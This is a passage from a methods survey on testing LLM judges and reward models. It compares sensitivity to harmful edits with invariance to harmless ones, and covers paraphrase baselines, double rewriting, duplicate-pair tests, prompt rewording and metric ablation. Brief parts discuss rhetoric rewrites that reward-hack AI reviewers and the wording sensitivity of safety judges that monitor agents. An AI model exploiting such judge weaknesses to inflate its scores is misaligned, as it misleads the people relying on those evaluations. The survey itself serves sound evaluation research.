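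Widening the scale from 1–3 to 1–5 helped only slightly. Doddapaneni and colleagues also looked at the explanations judges wrote when they gave the damaged answer the same score as the original. Some explanations mentioned the error, but most did not. The coarse scale was therefore a small part of the problem, and the judges had mostly missed the errors.

A strict judge can appear sensitive to errors without detecting them. One of the FBI tests showed the judge the original answer as a reference and measured how often it gave the damaged answer full marks. Llama 3 70B did so for only 1% to 5% of damaged answers, depending on the task, which made it appear to be the best of the four models. But it rarely gave full marks even to the control edits, which had nothing wrong with them (13%).

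### Why sensitivity needs invariance beside it

Llama's result is a reason to measure target and control edits together. Chen and colleagues do so with two numbers. If J(x) is the judge's verdict on a text and T(x) is the edited text, then:

- sensitivity R = the share of target edits for which J(T(x)) ≠ J(x)
- invariance S = the share of control edits for which J(T(x)) = J(x)

Neither S nor R is sufficient alone, because a judge can score perfectly on one of them without evaluating the quality it is named after. A judge that passes every text never changes its verdict, so S = 1 and R = 0, and it would get a perfect score on a test with only control edits. If a judge instead passes only the exact wording of the original, its verdict changes after every edit. It then has S = 0 and R = 1, which would be a perfect score on a test with only target edits.

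The average of S and R does not distinguish the two useless judges, because it is 0.5 for both. The smaller of S and R is 0 for both and 1 for a perfect judge, so Chen and colleagues overstate when they say that no single number that rises with S and R can separate a valid judge from a degenerate one. But a single number cannot show a developer which fault a metric has. A judge with S = 0.95 and R = 0.32 misses most errors, while one with S = 0.32 and R = 0.95 changes its score when someone reformats the text, yet both have the same average and the same minimum.

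If a judge passes each text at random with probability p, whatever the text contains, two verdicts agree with probability S = p² + (1 − p)² and differ with probability R = 2p(1 − p), so S + R = 1. A judge needs S + R above this baseline to show that it reacts more to target edits than to control edits.

The FBI results can be read this way, since they include both kinds of edit. The table covers GPT-4 Turbo scoring single answers with five prompts. R is an average over the four task types, weighted by the number of edits in each.

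| Prompt | S | R | S + R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.83 | 0.42 | 1.25 |
| Score with explanation | 0.71 | 0.52 | 1.23 |
| Explanation and scoring rubric | 0.96 | 0.33 | 1.29 |
| Explanation and named quality | 0.96 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Explanation, named quality and rubric | 0.97 | 0.31 | 1.28 |

Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that the simpler prompts work better because they catch more errors. But those prompts also made the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, change its score for more of the harmless edits, and the sum of the two kinds of mistake, missed errors and reactions to harmless edits, hardly varies. The prompts seem to have affected how readily the judge changes its score more than how well it recognises errors.

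The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With the rubric prompt, the score stayed the same for 85% of the errors in long-form writing, but for only 33% of the errors in reasoning problems.

### Comparing metrics at equal invariance

A tester can often adjust how readily a judge responds. Suppose a judge gives scores from 1 to 10, and the tester decides how large a change counts as a response. A fall from 8 to 7 counts with a cut-off of one point but not with a cut-off of three. When the cut-off is raised, fewer control edits produce a response, so S goes up, but fewer target edits do too, so R goes down. Plotting S and R for every cut-off gives a curve much like the ROC curve, which shows the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms in a medical test.

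Comparing two judges at a single point each can then rank the worse one higher. Suppose judge A always has S + R = 1, which is no better than chance, and judge B always has S + R = 1.1. If A operates at R = 0.9 and B at R = 0.2, A looks far more sensitive. But with a lower cut-off, B could also reach R = 0.9, where its S would be 0.2 and A's is only 0.1. B is better at every level of sensitivity. The fair comparison is between whole curves, or between the values of R at the same S.

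Real results often don't show which of two judges is better at recognising damage. For example, on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that judges score from 1 to 10, Hassell and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 69% of target edits made by one model, and GPT-5.6 Luna caught 65%. But DeepSeek also changed its score on 12% of the control edits, twice as many as Luna.

The rule for counting a score change has to be the same for both kinds of edit. In the MT-Bench test, Hassell and colleagues allowed the score to move by up to one point after a control edit, but counted any decrease after a target edit as a detection. A judge whose scores varied at random by up to a point would get a perfect S and still be credited with some detections, so S + R can exceed 1 for a judge that ignores the edits.

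Companies that sell access to models rarely let users adjust an internal threshold, so Chen and colleagues asked every judge for a graded score and applied the cut-offs themselves. This treats all judges the same way, but the curve then depends on how many different scores each judge uses. Some judges return only a few, which leaves few usable cut-offs.

### What seven judges missed

Chen and colleagues used this method to test whether seven judges notice overclaiming. The pairs came from four domains and had all passed the team's blinded annotation. At cut-offs where S was at least 0.90, the judges on average kept their verdict after 94.5% of control edits but changed it after only 31.9% of target edits.

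| Judge | S | R | R, wider claims | R, stronger claims | Usable cut-offs | Same score when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 9 | 0.41 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 7 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 4 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 | 9 | 0.68 |
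| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 6 | 0.97 |

The judges responded to overclaiming, changing their verdict about six times as often after a target edit as after a control edit. But even the best judge missed 44% of the changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 also repeated its score only 41% of the time when given the same text again, so repeatability is a poor guide to sensitivity in this group.

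The table ranks the judges only approximately, because they are only roughly matched on S, which ranges from 0.906 to 0.979. GLM had two usable cut-offs, and with a finer scale it might have caught more errors at an S closer to 0.90. All seven judges are small or fast models, and the strongest current models may do better.

Newer judges do miss many errors in other material. Hassell and colleagues tested three judges on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged about 98% of the original answers correctly, but it caught only 49% of the target edits when one model made them and 68% when another did. Some of the misses may be faulty edits, because a model rather than a person checked them. Across the study, switching between these two editing models changed the detection rate by 7.5 points on average, but the response to control edits by only 0.5 points.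 Detection rates from different sets of edits are therefore hard to compare.

### Wider claims and stronger claims

Chen and colleagues' main finding is that judges caught overclaiming more often when an edit made a claim cover more situations than when it made the claim more definite. The rates were 38.3% and 26.2%, a gap of 12.1 percentage points (95% interval 5.2 to 18.9). All seven judges showed this gap, though for Llama 4 Scout it was only 0.3 points. On the pairs where all three annotators had agreed, the gap was 12.5 points, so doubtful labels are an unlikely explanation.

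The two types of edit changed the length of the sentence by similar amounts, with medians of 5.0% and 5.3%, so the gap is unlikely to come from a judge overlooking smaller edits. Chen and colleagues also split the pairs by the direction of the change. The gap was 0.149 when the edit had lengthened the sentence and 0.073 when it had shortened it.

The results for single kinds of edit are more useful to someone who builds judges:

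| Edit | Type | R |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier | wider | 0.445 |
| Extend the claim to another domain | wider | 0.445 |
| Remove a condition | stronger | 0.379 |
| Turn one observation into a standing property | wider | 0.358 |
| Widen the population | wider | 0.299 |
| Add an intensifier | stronger | 0.235 |
| Remove a hedge | stronger | 0.210 |

Removing a condition doesn't fit the pattern, and its classification is debatable. Deleting "in dry soil" from a claim makes it cover more situations, so the new claim is arguably wider as well as stronger. Moving this edit to the other group would increase the gap to about 0.16. Chen and colleagues report that a different grouping they thought of after seeing the data explains the variation between edits somewhat better. The safest conclusion is that these judges often miss a deleted "may" or an added "substantially".

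The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Before the experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted a gap of 0.33 and decided that anything below 0.10 would count against their idea. The measured gap only just passed that threshold, and the lower end of its interval is below 0.10. They don't report results separately for the four domains, so the gap could be much larger in some than in others. They also claim in the abstract that telling a model to be accurate affects the two types of overclaiming in opposite directions, but in the body of the paper they list that experiment as not done.

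### Whether this had been measured before

Doddapaneni and colleagues measured both the sensitivity and the invariance of LLM judges in 2024, with people deciding which edits deserved a lower score. Chen and colleagues are therefore wrong when they write that, to their knowledge, earlier tests of judges had measured only invariance. In 2021, Sai and colleagues had measured how 25 metrics responded to both target and control edits, although none of the metrics was an LLM judge. The testing software by Dev and colleagues also makes both kinds of edit. Chen and colleagues cite Dev and colleagues, but not the other two studies.

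Chen and colleagues add a comparison of prompts and models at equal invariance, and they used blinded annotators. Doddapaneni and colleagues report how often scores stayed the same for each prompt but don't make this comparison, so they recommend prompts that may only make the judge more likely to change its scores. Separating wider from stronger claims is also new as a test of judges, although Chen and colleagues credit earlier work with noticing the distinction.

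### Making the output worse step by step

Graded degradation tests whether a metric distinguishes a small error from a large one, which a matched pair can't show because it has only two versions. The tester makes a series of versions, each worse than the last, and checks that the score falls at every step.

The simplest method is to use edits whose severity can be adjusted. *BabelJudge* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, has five such edits. One deletes a chosen fraction of the sentences from the end, and others shuffle sentences or alter numbers. Another pads the answer with repeated sentences, so the text gets longer as it gets worse. A judge that rewards length will raise its score as the padding increases, which makes the fault easy to see.

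In *Can we trust the judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025) did this for factual accuracy. They took 100 questions with reference answers and made five versions of each answer. The first was a faithful paraphrase. For the others, a program found the facts in the answer and set aside those that shared words with the question. A language model ranked the rest by importance, and the program divided most of them into four groups, each with a mix of important and minor facts. The second version had one group falsified, and each later version added another. The versions are therefore fairly certain to be in order of accuracy, even if the drops in accuracy between them differ in size.

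Each metric's scores were correlated with the level of damage. A perfect result is −1, because scores should fall as damage increases. Unlike Kendall's τ, Pearson's correlation also depends on whether the scores fall in a straight line.

| Method | Pearson | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Six LLM judges | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS factual correctness | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| RAGAS variant with open models (two versions) | −0.82 and −0.83 | −0.96 and −0.94 |

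RAGAS is a set of metrics for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Its factual correctness metric splits the answer and the reference into separate claims and counts how many match. The metric's average score fell steadily from 1 to about 0.2 as the answers got worse. The average score from Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically as a judge, fell much less, because it scored accurate paraphrases too low and badly damaged answers too high. A single correlation would not reveal this, so the average score at each level of damage is worth plotting.

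Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that metrics like RAGAS track factual errors better than LLM judges do. But the test favours RAGAS, because it defines the level of damage by the number of false claims, and RAGAS counts claims. In their example, the question is from whom the United States won its independence. The second version of the answer gets the date of the Declaration wrong, and the next two add further errors, but all three still mention British rule. Only the last version changes this to Spanish rule. A judge that mainly scores whether the question was answered correctly would be right to keep its score high until then.

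Two evaluators checked the damaged answers for only 20 questions, comparing the program's versions with an expert's. They mostly found no difference in quality, but their agreement was low (kappa = 0.113). Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that some edits leave the core of a long answer intact and that the same level can mean more damage in a short answer than in a long one. A metric that ranks the five versions of one answer correctly may therefore still give misleading scores when a tester compares answers to different questions.

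## Comparing with edits that should change nothing

Suppose a tester changes a dose in a medical answer from 5 mg to 50 mg, and an LLM judge's score falls from 8 to 7. The tester can't tell from this fall alone whether the judge reacted to the dangerous dose or whether its scores move by a point after any change to the text.

The invariance figure S summarises how a metric responds to control edits, which should not change its score. S gives a fair comparison only if the harmless edits resemble the harmful ones in everything except the construct being measured. If a program reformats some texts and a language model inserts errors into others, the two groups also differ in how much text changed and in what produced the new words.

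### Every edit changes several things at once

In causal inference, a compound treatment is an intervention that changes several things together. Swapping "he" for "she" in a patient's record is a compound treatment because it changes both the patient's gender and the words in the model's input. The two words also appear in different contexts in the training data. A tester can change the gender only by changing the words that express it, so if the diagnosis then changes, the gender, the wording or both may be responsible.

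Drug trials have the same problem, because patients who take a pill get both the drug and the expectation of getting better. The placebo group gets only the expectation. For a text, the nearest thing to a placebo is a paraphrase that changes about as many words as the target edit but keeps the meaning the same.

### Cases chosen for their high scores

Testers often edit only outputs that scored well, which leaves the score room to fall. But scores selected for being high will fall on average after any edit, even a harmless one.

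The reason is measurement error, part of which is the judge's reaction to one particular wording. Outputs with very high scores tend to have had lucky errors, and a rewrite replaces the lucky error with a new one. If scores average μ and their reliability across wordings is r, an output that first scored x has an expected score after harmless rewording of about

μ + r(x − μ)

If scores average 6 and have a reliability of 0.8, outputs that scored 9 will average 8.4 after a paraphrase, a drop of 0.6 points even though the paraphrase did no damage. Running the judge at temperature 0 makes its output as repeatable as possible, but it doesn't prevent this drop, because the score for the reworded text still has a new error.

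Low scores should rise for the same reason. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), language models rewrote the rhetoric of scientific papers and AI reviewers scored the results. Among papers with low original ratings, the average presentation score rose from 2.65 to 2.84 after rewrites that made the rhetoric about evidence more positive, and to 2.90 after rewrites that made it more negative. Better prose from the rewriting model could also explain both increases.

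The remedy is to make a control edit of every selected case. Let f(x) be the original's score, f(x_t) the score after the target edit and f(x_c) the score after the control edit. The extra drop caused by the target edit is then

[f(x) − f(x_t)] − [f(x) − f(x_c)] = f(x_c) − f(x_t)

The inflated score of the original cancels out, so the tester is really comparing two edited texts.

### Paraphrases of the same size

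*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea in detail. It studies how language models answer questions, but its design also applies to metrics if a judge's score replaces the answer.

One study used 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender had no bearing on the diagnosis. One version of each question swapped the gender terms. In another, GPT-5.2 paraphrased a sentence, changing about the same share of tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer after 14.9% of the gender swaps and 14.1% of the paraphrases, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.27). Someone who saw only the gender-swap result might have concluded that the model's diagnoses depended heavily on gender. A model with 70 billion parameters did change its answer more often after gender swaps than after paraphrases (7.4% against 6.0%, p = 0.04), but the difference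 was only 1.4 percentage points.

The comparison is paired. For each case i, with target edit x′ and paraphrase x″, Yang and colleagues compute

Δᵢ = d(xᵢ, xᵢ′) − d(xᵢ, xᵢ″)

where d is the size of the change in the model's output. They then test whether the average Δ is above zero. For d they mainly use the distance between the model's answer probabilities before and after the edit. A fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 is a real change, but the answer doesn't flip. In simulations, these probability measures detected moderate effects that flip rates mostly missed. Someone testing a metric should likewise compare graded scores where they exist, and not just passes and fails.

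Matching the size of the edits matters because larger paraphrases cause more flips. On one question, about whether a patient could manage at home, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%. Comparing a one-word target edit with a full rewrite will therefore make the edit's effect look too small, and comparing a long target edit with a one-word paraphrase will make it look too large.

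Yang and colleagues gave the paraphrasing model up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point of the target. This worked for small edits. For example, when a gender swap changed one of a text's 58 tokens, the paraphrase changed "somewhat" to "fairly". But when the target edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came close enough, and the rest fell short by an average of 27 percentage points.

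They then repeated an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. It used 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions and four kinds of edit: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language. With two models and five measures of change, there were 120 tests. After correction for multiple testing, the edit had a larger effect than paraphrasing in only 5 of them.

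All five involved colourful language and the smaller model. They cover only two of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, because several measures flagged the same combination. Colourful language was one of the edits whose paraphrases were often too small, which would exaggerate its effect. Half of those paraphrases, though, reached at least 97% of the target size.

#### Checking the check

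A test that rejects 115 of 120 effects might be too insensitive to detect real ones. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender terms and asked whether the patient was male. The answer flipped 87% of the time with the smaller model and 96% with the larger, far above the paraphrase rate. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient a year older. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect and the fifth was just below the usual threshold (p = 0.046), which is unremarkable among five tests.

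That positive control is easy to pass, so an experiment with a subtler effect is more informative. Two models classified 4,472 biographies as describing professors or nurses. Changing a biography's gender terms to female lowered the larger model's log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Its answer flipped only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase, but the shift away from "professor" was clear. The method can therefore detect small effects when it is given thousands of cases instead of 100.

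#### Why repeating the same prompt is not enough

An easier baseline is to run the unchanged prompt several times and see how much the answer varies. Yang and colleagues tried this with ten samples per prompt. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit changed the answers more than repetition did, but in 12 of those 14 its effect did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. Repetition measures only the randomness in generating an answer, so it misses the model's sensitivity to wording. The two tests also use different statistics, and the paraphrase test is harder to pass, so the choice of baseline may not explain all 12.

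#### What a null result means here

Paraphrases sometimes change the meaning. In a patient's description, for example, a small change of wording can alter which symptom seems most important. The baseline then includes some real effects, so the target edit needs a larger effect to be distinguished from it. This makes the test conservative, and a null result means only that the target edit's effect was indistinguishable from that of paraphrasing.

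Most of these tests can also miss a real effect because they compare the size of changes and ignore their direction. Suppose a target edit lowers every score by one point, while paraphrases raise half the scores by a point and lower the other half. The average size of the change is one point for both, so Δ is zero, even though the target edit clearly has an effect. This may matter for the study's results on high-stakes decisions about people, where changing a person's race, gender or age shifted the log-odds of a "yes" by as much as 1.0 on average, yet none of the 14 changes exceeded the paraphrase baseline. Someone testing a metric usually knows which way the score should move, so they should use the signed difference f(x_c) − f(x_t).

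### Rewriting twice

A language model that edits a text also tends to correct typos and smooth the grammar, even when the instructions say to change nothing else. A metric that penalises typos will then score the rewrite higher than the original, whatever change the tester asked for.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting the text twice. They studied reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. To measure the effect of positive sentiment, for example, they have GPT-4o turn a positive review into a negative one, then turn the negative one back into a positive one. They compare these two rewrites and ignore the original. If R is the score and Re(y, w) is a rewrite of y with the attribute present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0), the effect for a text that starts with the attribute is

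R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

For a text that starts without the attribute, it is R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect on its score. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One review, which began "It wsa great to see", scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see" but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. The second rewrite restored the vowel, beginning "It was great to see", and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the whole set, the error from single rewriting grew as they added more typos, but the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero.

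The proof that the rewriter's artefacts cancel assumes that the rewriter introduces the same kinds of artefact when adding an attribute as when removing it, and that an artefact changes the score by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. *RewardExplainer* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the first assumption. In its tests, GPT-5-mini rated simple rewrites at 9.38 out of 10 when they added an attribute and 7.97 when they removed one. These ratings cover the rewrite's overall quality, not just its artefacts, but a rewriter that is worse at removing attributes may well introduce different artefacts when it does so.

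A text that has been through the rewriter twice may also be more polished than one that has been through once. If the second pass adds an amount a to the score, the estimate is too high by a for texts that start with the attribute and too low by a for texts that start without it. These errors cancel if the test uses equal numbers of each. But people who test metrics usually start only from good outputs, which makes the metric look more sensitive than it is. They can avoid this by having one model write both a damaged version and a harmless paraphrase of each output, then comparing the two, since both have been rewritten once.

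The correction can change conclusions about real scorers. Using it, Reber and colleagues found that answer length affected several leading reward models much less than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. Nobody knows the true effect in those cases, so this is weaker evidence than the typo experiment.

Later work does not always use double rewriting. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats perfect rewrites as unattainable and uses approximate ones. *DynaCF* (2026) measures how much a reward model relies on features like formatting and tone by comparing the original answer with rewrites that neutralise them. This measure therefore also includes the effect of anything else the rewriter changed.

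### Two identical outputs

In the strictest control, a tester makes no edit and asks the judge which of two identical outputs is better. The only correct answer is a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls a preference between duplicates "dark current", after the signal that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

Even this test can mislead if it mixes different kinds of input. Llama-3.1-8B preferred one of two duplicates in 80 of 120 trials, but all 80 used blank inputs, with empty texts in 40 and only spaces in the other 40. The judge declared a tie on all 40 pairs of ordinary text. Many systems would reject blank inputs before they reached a judge. The 80 failures are also weaker evidence than 80 different prompts would give, because each group of 40 repeated a single prompt.

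#### Running both orders

When the two outputs differ, the tester has to show the judge each pair in both orders. Usami and colleagues did this with 60 pairs of texts that were worded differently but met the same list of requirements. If the list covers everything that matters, the judge should call a tie.

| Judge | Trials with a preference | Pairs: same text chosen twice | Pairs: same position chosen twice | Pairs: preference in one order only |
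|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 2 | 58 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.2% | 27 | 32 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.8% | 0 | 5 | 21 |

The first two judges have almost the same rate of false preferences, but for different reasons. Llama nearly always chose by position. Qwen2.5-14B chose the same text in both orders for 27 pairs, so it was responding to something in the text, either an irrelevant surface feature or a real quality missing from the list.

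#### Passing the test without being useful

A judge that always declares a tie would pass the duplicate test, so Usami and colleagues also tested whether judges could recognise the better of two different answers. They took 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public set of better and worse answers. For each question, the judge compared the better answer with a copy of itself and with a worse answer of similar length.

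The judges worked under two sets of instructions, a neutral one to choose the better answer and a strict one to choose an answer only if it had a material advantage. A judge passed if its results showed with 95% confidence that it preferred a duplicate less than 5% of the time and chose the better answer at least 75% of the time. The table includes gpt-oss-120b, which was tested later on the same questions.

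| Judge | Instructions | Preferences between duplicates | Better answer chosen | Lower 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | neutral | 2 of 102 | 89.2% | 85.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | strict | 0 of 102 | 86.8% | 82.4% |

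Under the strict instructions, both Qwen judges made no errors on duplicates but still missed the usefulness threshold. Qwen3.6-35B missed it by only half a point, so it may still be usable. Qwen2.5-32B had a larger problem because it produced 67 ties in 204 comparisons, compared with 1 under the neutral instructions. The strict instructions also cut its wrong choices from 35 to 16, so they are the better option if a wrong choice is considered more than about three and a half times as bad as a tie.

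The order of the answers also mattered here. Under the strict instructions, Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer 46% of the time in one order and 72% in the other, so testing only one order could have produced either number.

By contrast, the neutral version of gpt-oss-120b was good at choosing the better answer but failed the first test because it preferred one duplicate over the other twice. With 0 in 102, the upper limit on the true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/102), or 2.9%. With 2 in 102, it is 6.0%, so the data don't rule out a rate above 5%, but they don't establish one either.

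#### A weak subset behind a good average

Usami and colleagues then ran another judge, Qwen3.5-35B, on 485 new questions. It never preferred a duplicate and passed the usefulness test under both sets of instructions. Under the strict instructions, it chose the better answer in 773 of 970 comparisons (80%). That rate was only 38% (58 of 154) on questions that tested whether an answer followed precise instructions, compared with 88% on the rest.

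The 38% comes from 77 questions, each presented in two orders, and counts ties as failures, so it doesn't mean the judge did worse than guessing. Still, the overall pass would have badly misled a team that wanted a judge of instruction-following.

#### Different texts that are certainly equivalent

Exact duplicates test only the simplest case, and people may disagree about whether two differently worded answers are equally good. With computer programs, equivalence can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 small tasks, each with a reference program, a different program that did the same thing and a faulty one. They ran the programs on every permitted input to confirm which were equivalent. Three judges declared a tie for all 96 equivalent pairs in both orders, and all three passed the usefulness test by a wide margin. The tasks came from only eight simple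 templates, so harder code might give worse results.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

A tester can also reword the judge's instructions and leave the output alone. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed the order of the score descriptions, or replaced the scores 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals. GPT-4o gave a different score to 16% to 28% of outputs, depending on the dataset and the change. These figures include any changes that would have occurred if GPT-4o had seen the same prompt again.

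Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, make that subtraction. They gave 25 judges 880 items in two wordings, such as asking whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate", and ran each wording twice. The cost of rewording is

Δ = agreement between wordings − agreement with itself on the same wording

Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, on average by 18.1 percentage points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, by 5.7 for judging whether a statement was true, by 4.5 for choosing the response people preferred and by 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. After allowing for the similarity of judges from the same company, only the first two losses were clearly above 2 points, the smallest loss that Bellibatlu and colleagues consider meaningful in practice.

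Most of the gap between coherence and the other tasks comes from coherence's five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. Grouping the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low reduced the loss from 18.1 points to 7.4.

Subtracting noise can also make two models that are about equally unstable in use look very different. On coherence, one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating under both wordings 62.8% of the time, and Llama 3 8B did so 66.8% of the time. When the prompt was unchanged, DeepSeek repeated its rating only 63.0% of the time, while Llama always did. Subtracting this noise puts the effect of rewording at 0.2 percentage points for DeepSeek and 33.2 for Llama.

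The formula explains this. If a judge gives answer k with probability p_k under one wording and q_k under the other, then for each item

Δ = −½ Σ (p_k − q_k)²

Δ is −1 for a judge that always says yes under one wording and always says no under the other, but only −0.04 for a judge that says yes 60% of the time under the first and 40% under the second. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret Δ when a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. By the formula, Δ is also below zero whenever wording has any effect, so its size is more informative than its statistical significance.

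In an earlier version of this benchmark, since withdrawn, one instruction meant as a control edit reversed the meaning of the answers, so a judge that was right both times appeared inconsistent. The new version has automatic checks for such reversals, but no independent reviewer has confirmed that the instructions in each of its 40 pairs call for the same judgement.

### Rewriting a safety policy

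Safety judges read a written policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then decide whether the agent behaved safely. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested these judges with both kinds of edit. The control edits changed the policy's grammar or vocabulary, or moved its exceptions to the front. All three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved the policy's meaning in six respects, including its scope and how much risk it allowed. The target edit replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks.

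| Judge | Disagreement with itself | Extra flips, equivalent rewrites | Flips, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The third column is the flip rate minus the rate at which the judge disagrees with itself. Without that subtraction, GPT-5.4-mini would look among the least stable, although the rewrites added little to its ordinary noise. The largest effect of any single type of rewrite was 10.4 points, from changing the grammar of a policy given to Gemini. For DeepSeek, the largest was 9.1 points, from moving the exceptions to the front.

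For every judge Weng and colleagues tested, making the policy lenient flipped at least four times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did, and almost all of the flips under the lenient policy went in the right direction, from unsafe to safe. These results don't support their conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength and cannot tell them apart. For Gemini, the two effects are closer in size only if every malformed answer counts as a flip, which raises its flip rate under the rewrites from 7.6% to 26.6%. The rewrites do show that wording affects some verdicts, which matters when two agents have similar safety scores.

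Weng and colleagues also highlight that 18% to 43% of flips, not of all verdicts, occurred on clear cases after equivalent rewrites. They call this share an upper bound because moving an exception may change which rule seems most important. Flips spread randomly across cases and rewrites would produce a similar share, about 30%, because half the cases in their main sample with ambiguity labels were clear and three of the five types of rewrite were equivalent.

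GPT-5.6-sol had 31% of its flips there, even though equivalent rewrites caused no extra flips. That share alone lowers its overall invariance score to 0.54 out of 1, which Weng and colleagues label "fragile". The separate rates in the table are a better guide than the combined score.

The results also depend on the policy. When Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a differently structured policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least affected by rewriting among the four smaller judges to the most affected. A team that relies on a safety judge should therefore run this test on the policy it uses.

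## Removing parts of the metric or of its input

Control edits can show that a metric reacts to harmless changes, but not which part of the metric is responsible. Testers can find out with an ablation, which means removing one of three things: a sub-score from a composite metric, an input to the metric (such as the question, a source document, a reference or a rubric), or a necessary passage from the output.

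### Dropping a sub-score

Suppose a composite metric of factual accuracy gives a weight of 0.5 to entailment, 0.3 to word overlap with a reference and 0.2 to fluency. The entailment score comes from a model that estimates whether the output follows from a source text. A tester inserts a false fact, which lowers entailment by 0.40 and overlap by 0.02. A paraphrase with the same meaning lowers them by 0.03 and 0.35. Neither edit changes fluency, so the composite falls by

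- false fact: 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.206
- paraphrase: 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.120

The harmless edit lowers the score by more than half as much as the false fact does. To find out why, the tester removes each component in turn and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. Without overlap, for example, the weight of entailment becomes 0.5/0.7, or 0.714.

| Version | Fall after false fact | Fall after paraphrase | Ratio |
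|---|---|---|---|
| Full composite | 0.206 | 0.120 | 1.7 |
| Without overlap | 0.286 | 0.021 | 13.3 |
| Without fluency | 0.258 | 0.150 | 1.7 |
| Without entailment | 0.012 | 0.210 | 0.06 |

A component's contribution is the full metric's response minus the response without that component, calculated separately for target and control edits. Overlap contributes 0.206 − 0.286 = −0.080 to the response to the false fact and 0.120 − 0.021 = +0.099 to the response to the paraphrase. It weakens the response to a real error and causes most of the response to a harmless edit, so on this evidence the metric is better without it.

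Rescaling affects the answer. If the tester deleted the overlap term without rescaling, the falls would be 0.200 and 0.015, and overlap would seem to help slightly with the false fact (+0.006). That calculation shows where the current metric's fall comes from. A developer considering dropping overlap needs the rescaled version, because dropping it would give the other components more weight.

Rescaling can also make a removal look better than it is. Dropping fluency raises the metric's response to both the false fact and the paraphrase by a quarter, so the metric is no better at telling them apart. Fluency seems useless here only because neither edit damaged it, whereas jumbling the word order would.

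### Components that detect the same errors

Removing one component at a time can badly understate how much each contributes. Suppose a metric fails an output if either of two fact-checkers flags it, and both catch the same 60 of 100 false facts. The metric still catches all 60 if only one fact-checker is removed, so each seems to contribute nothing. If a developer therefore dropped both, the metric would catch none. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes the same problem inside language models, where two identical representations each look unimportant if a prediction needs only one of them.

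The simplest remedy is to remove suspected duplicates together. When it isn't clear which components overlap, testers can use the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. It averages a component's contribution over every order in which the components could join the metric. If v(S) is the performance of a metric with the set of components S, and there are n components in all, the value of component i is

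φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

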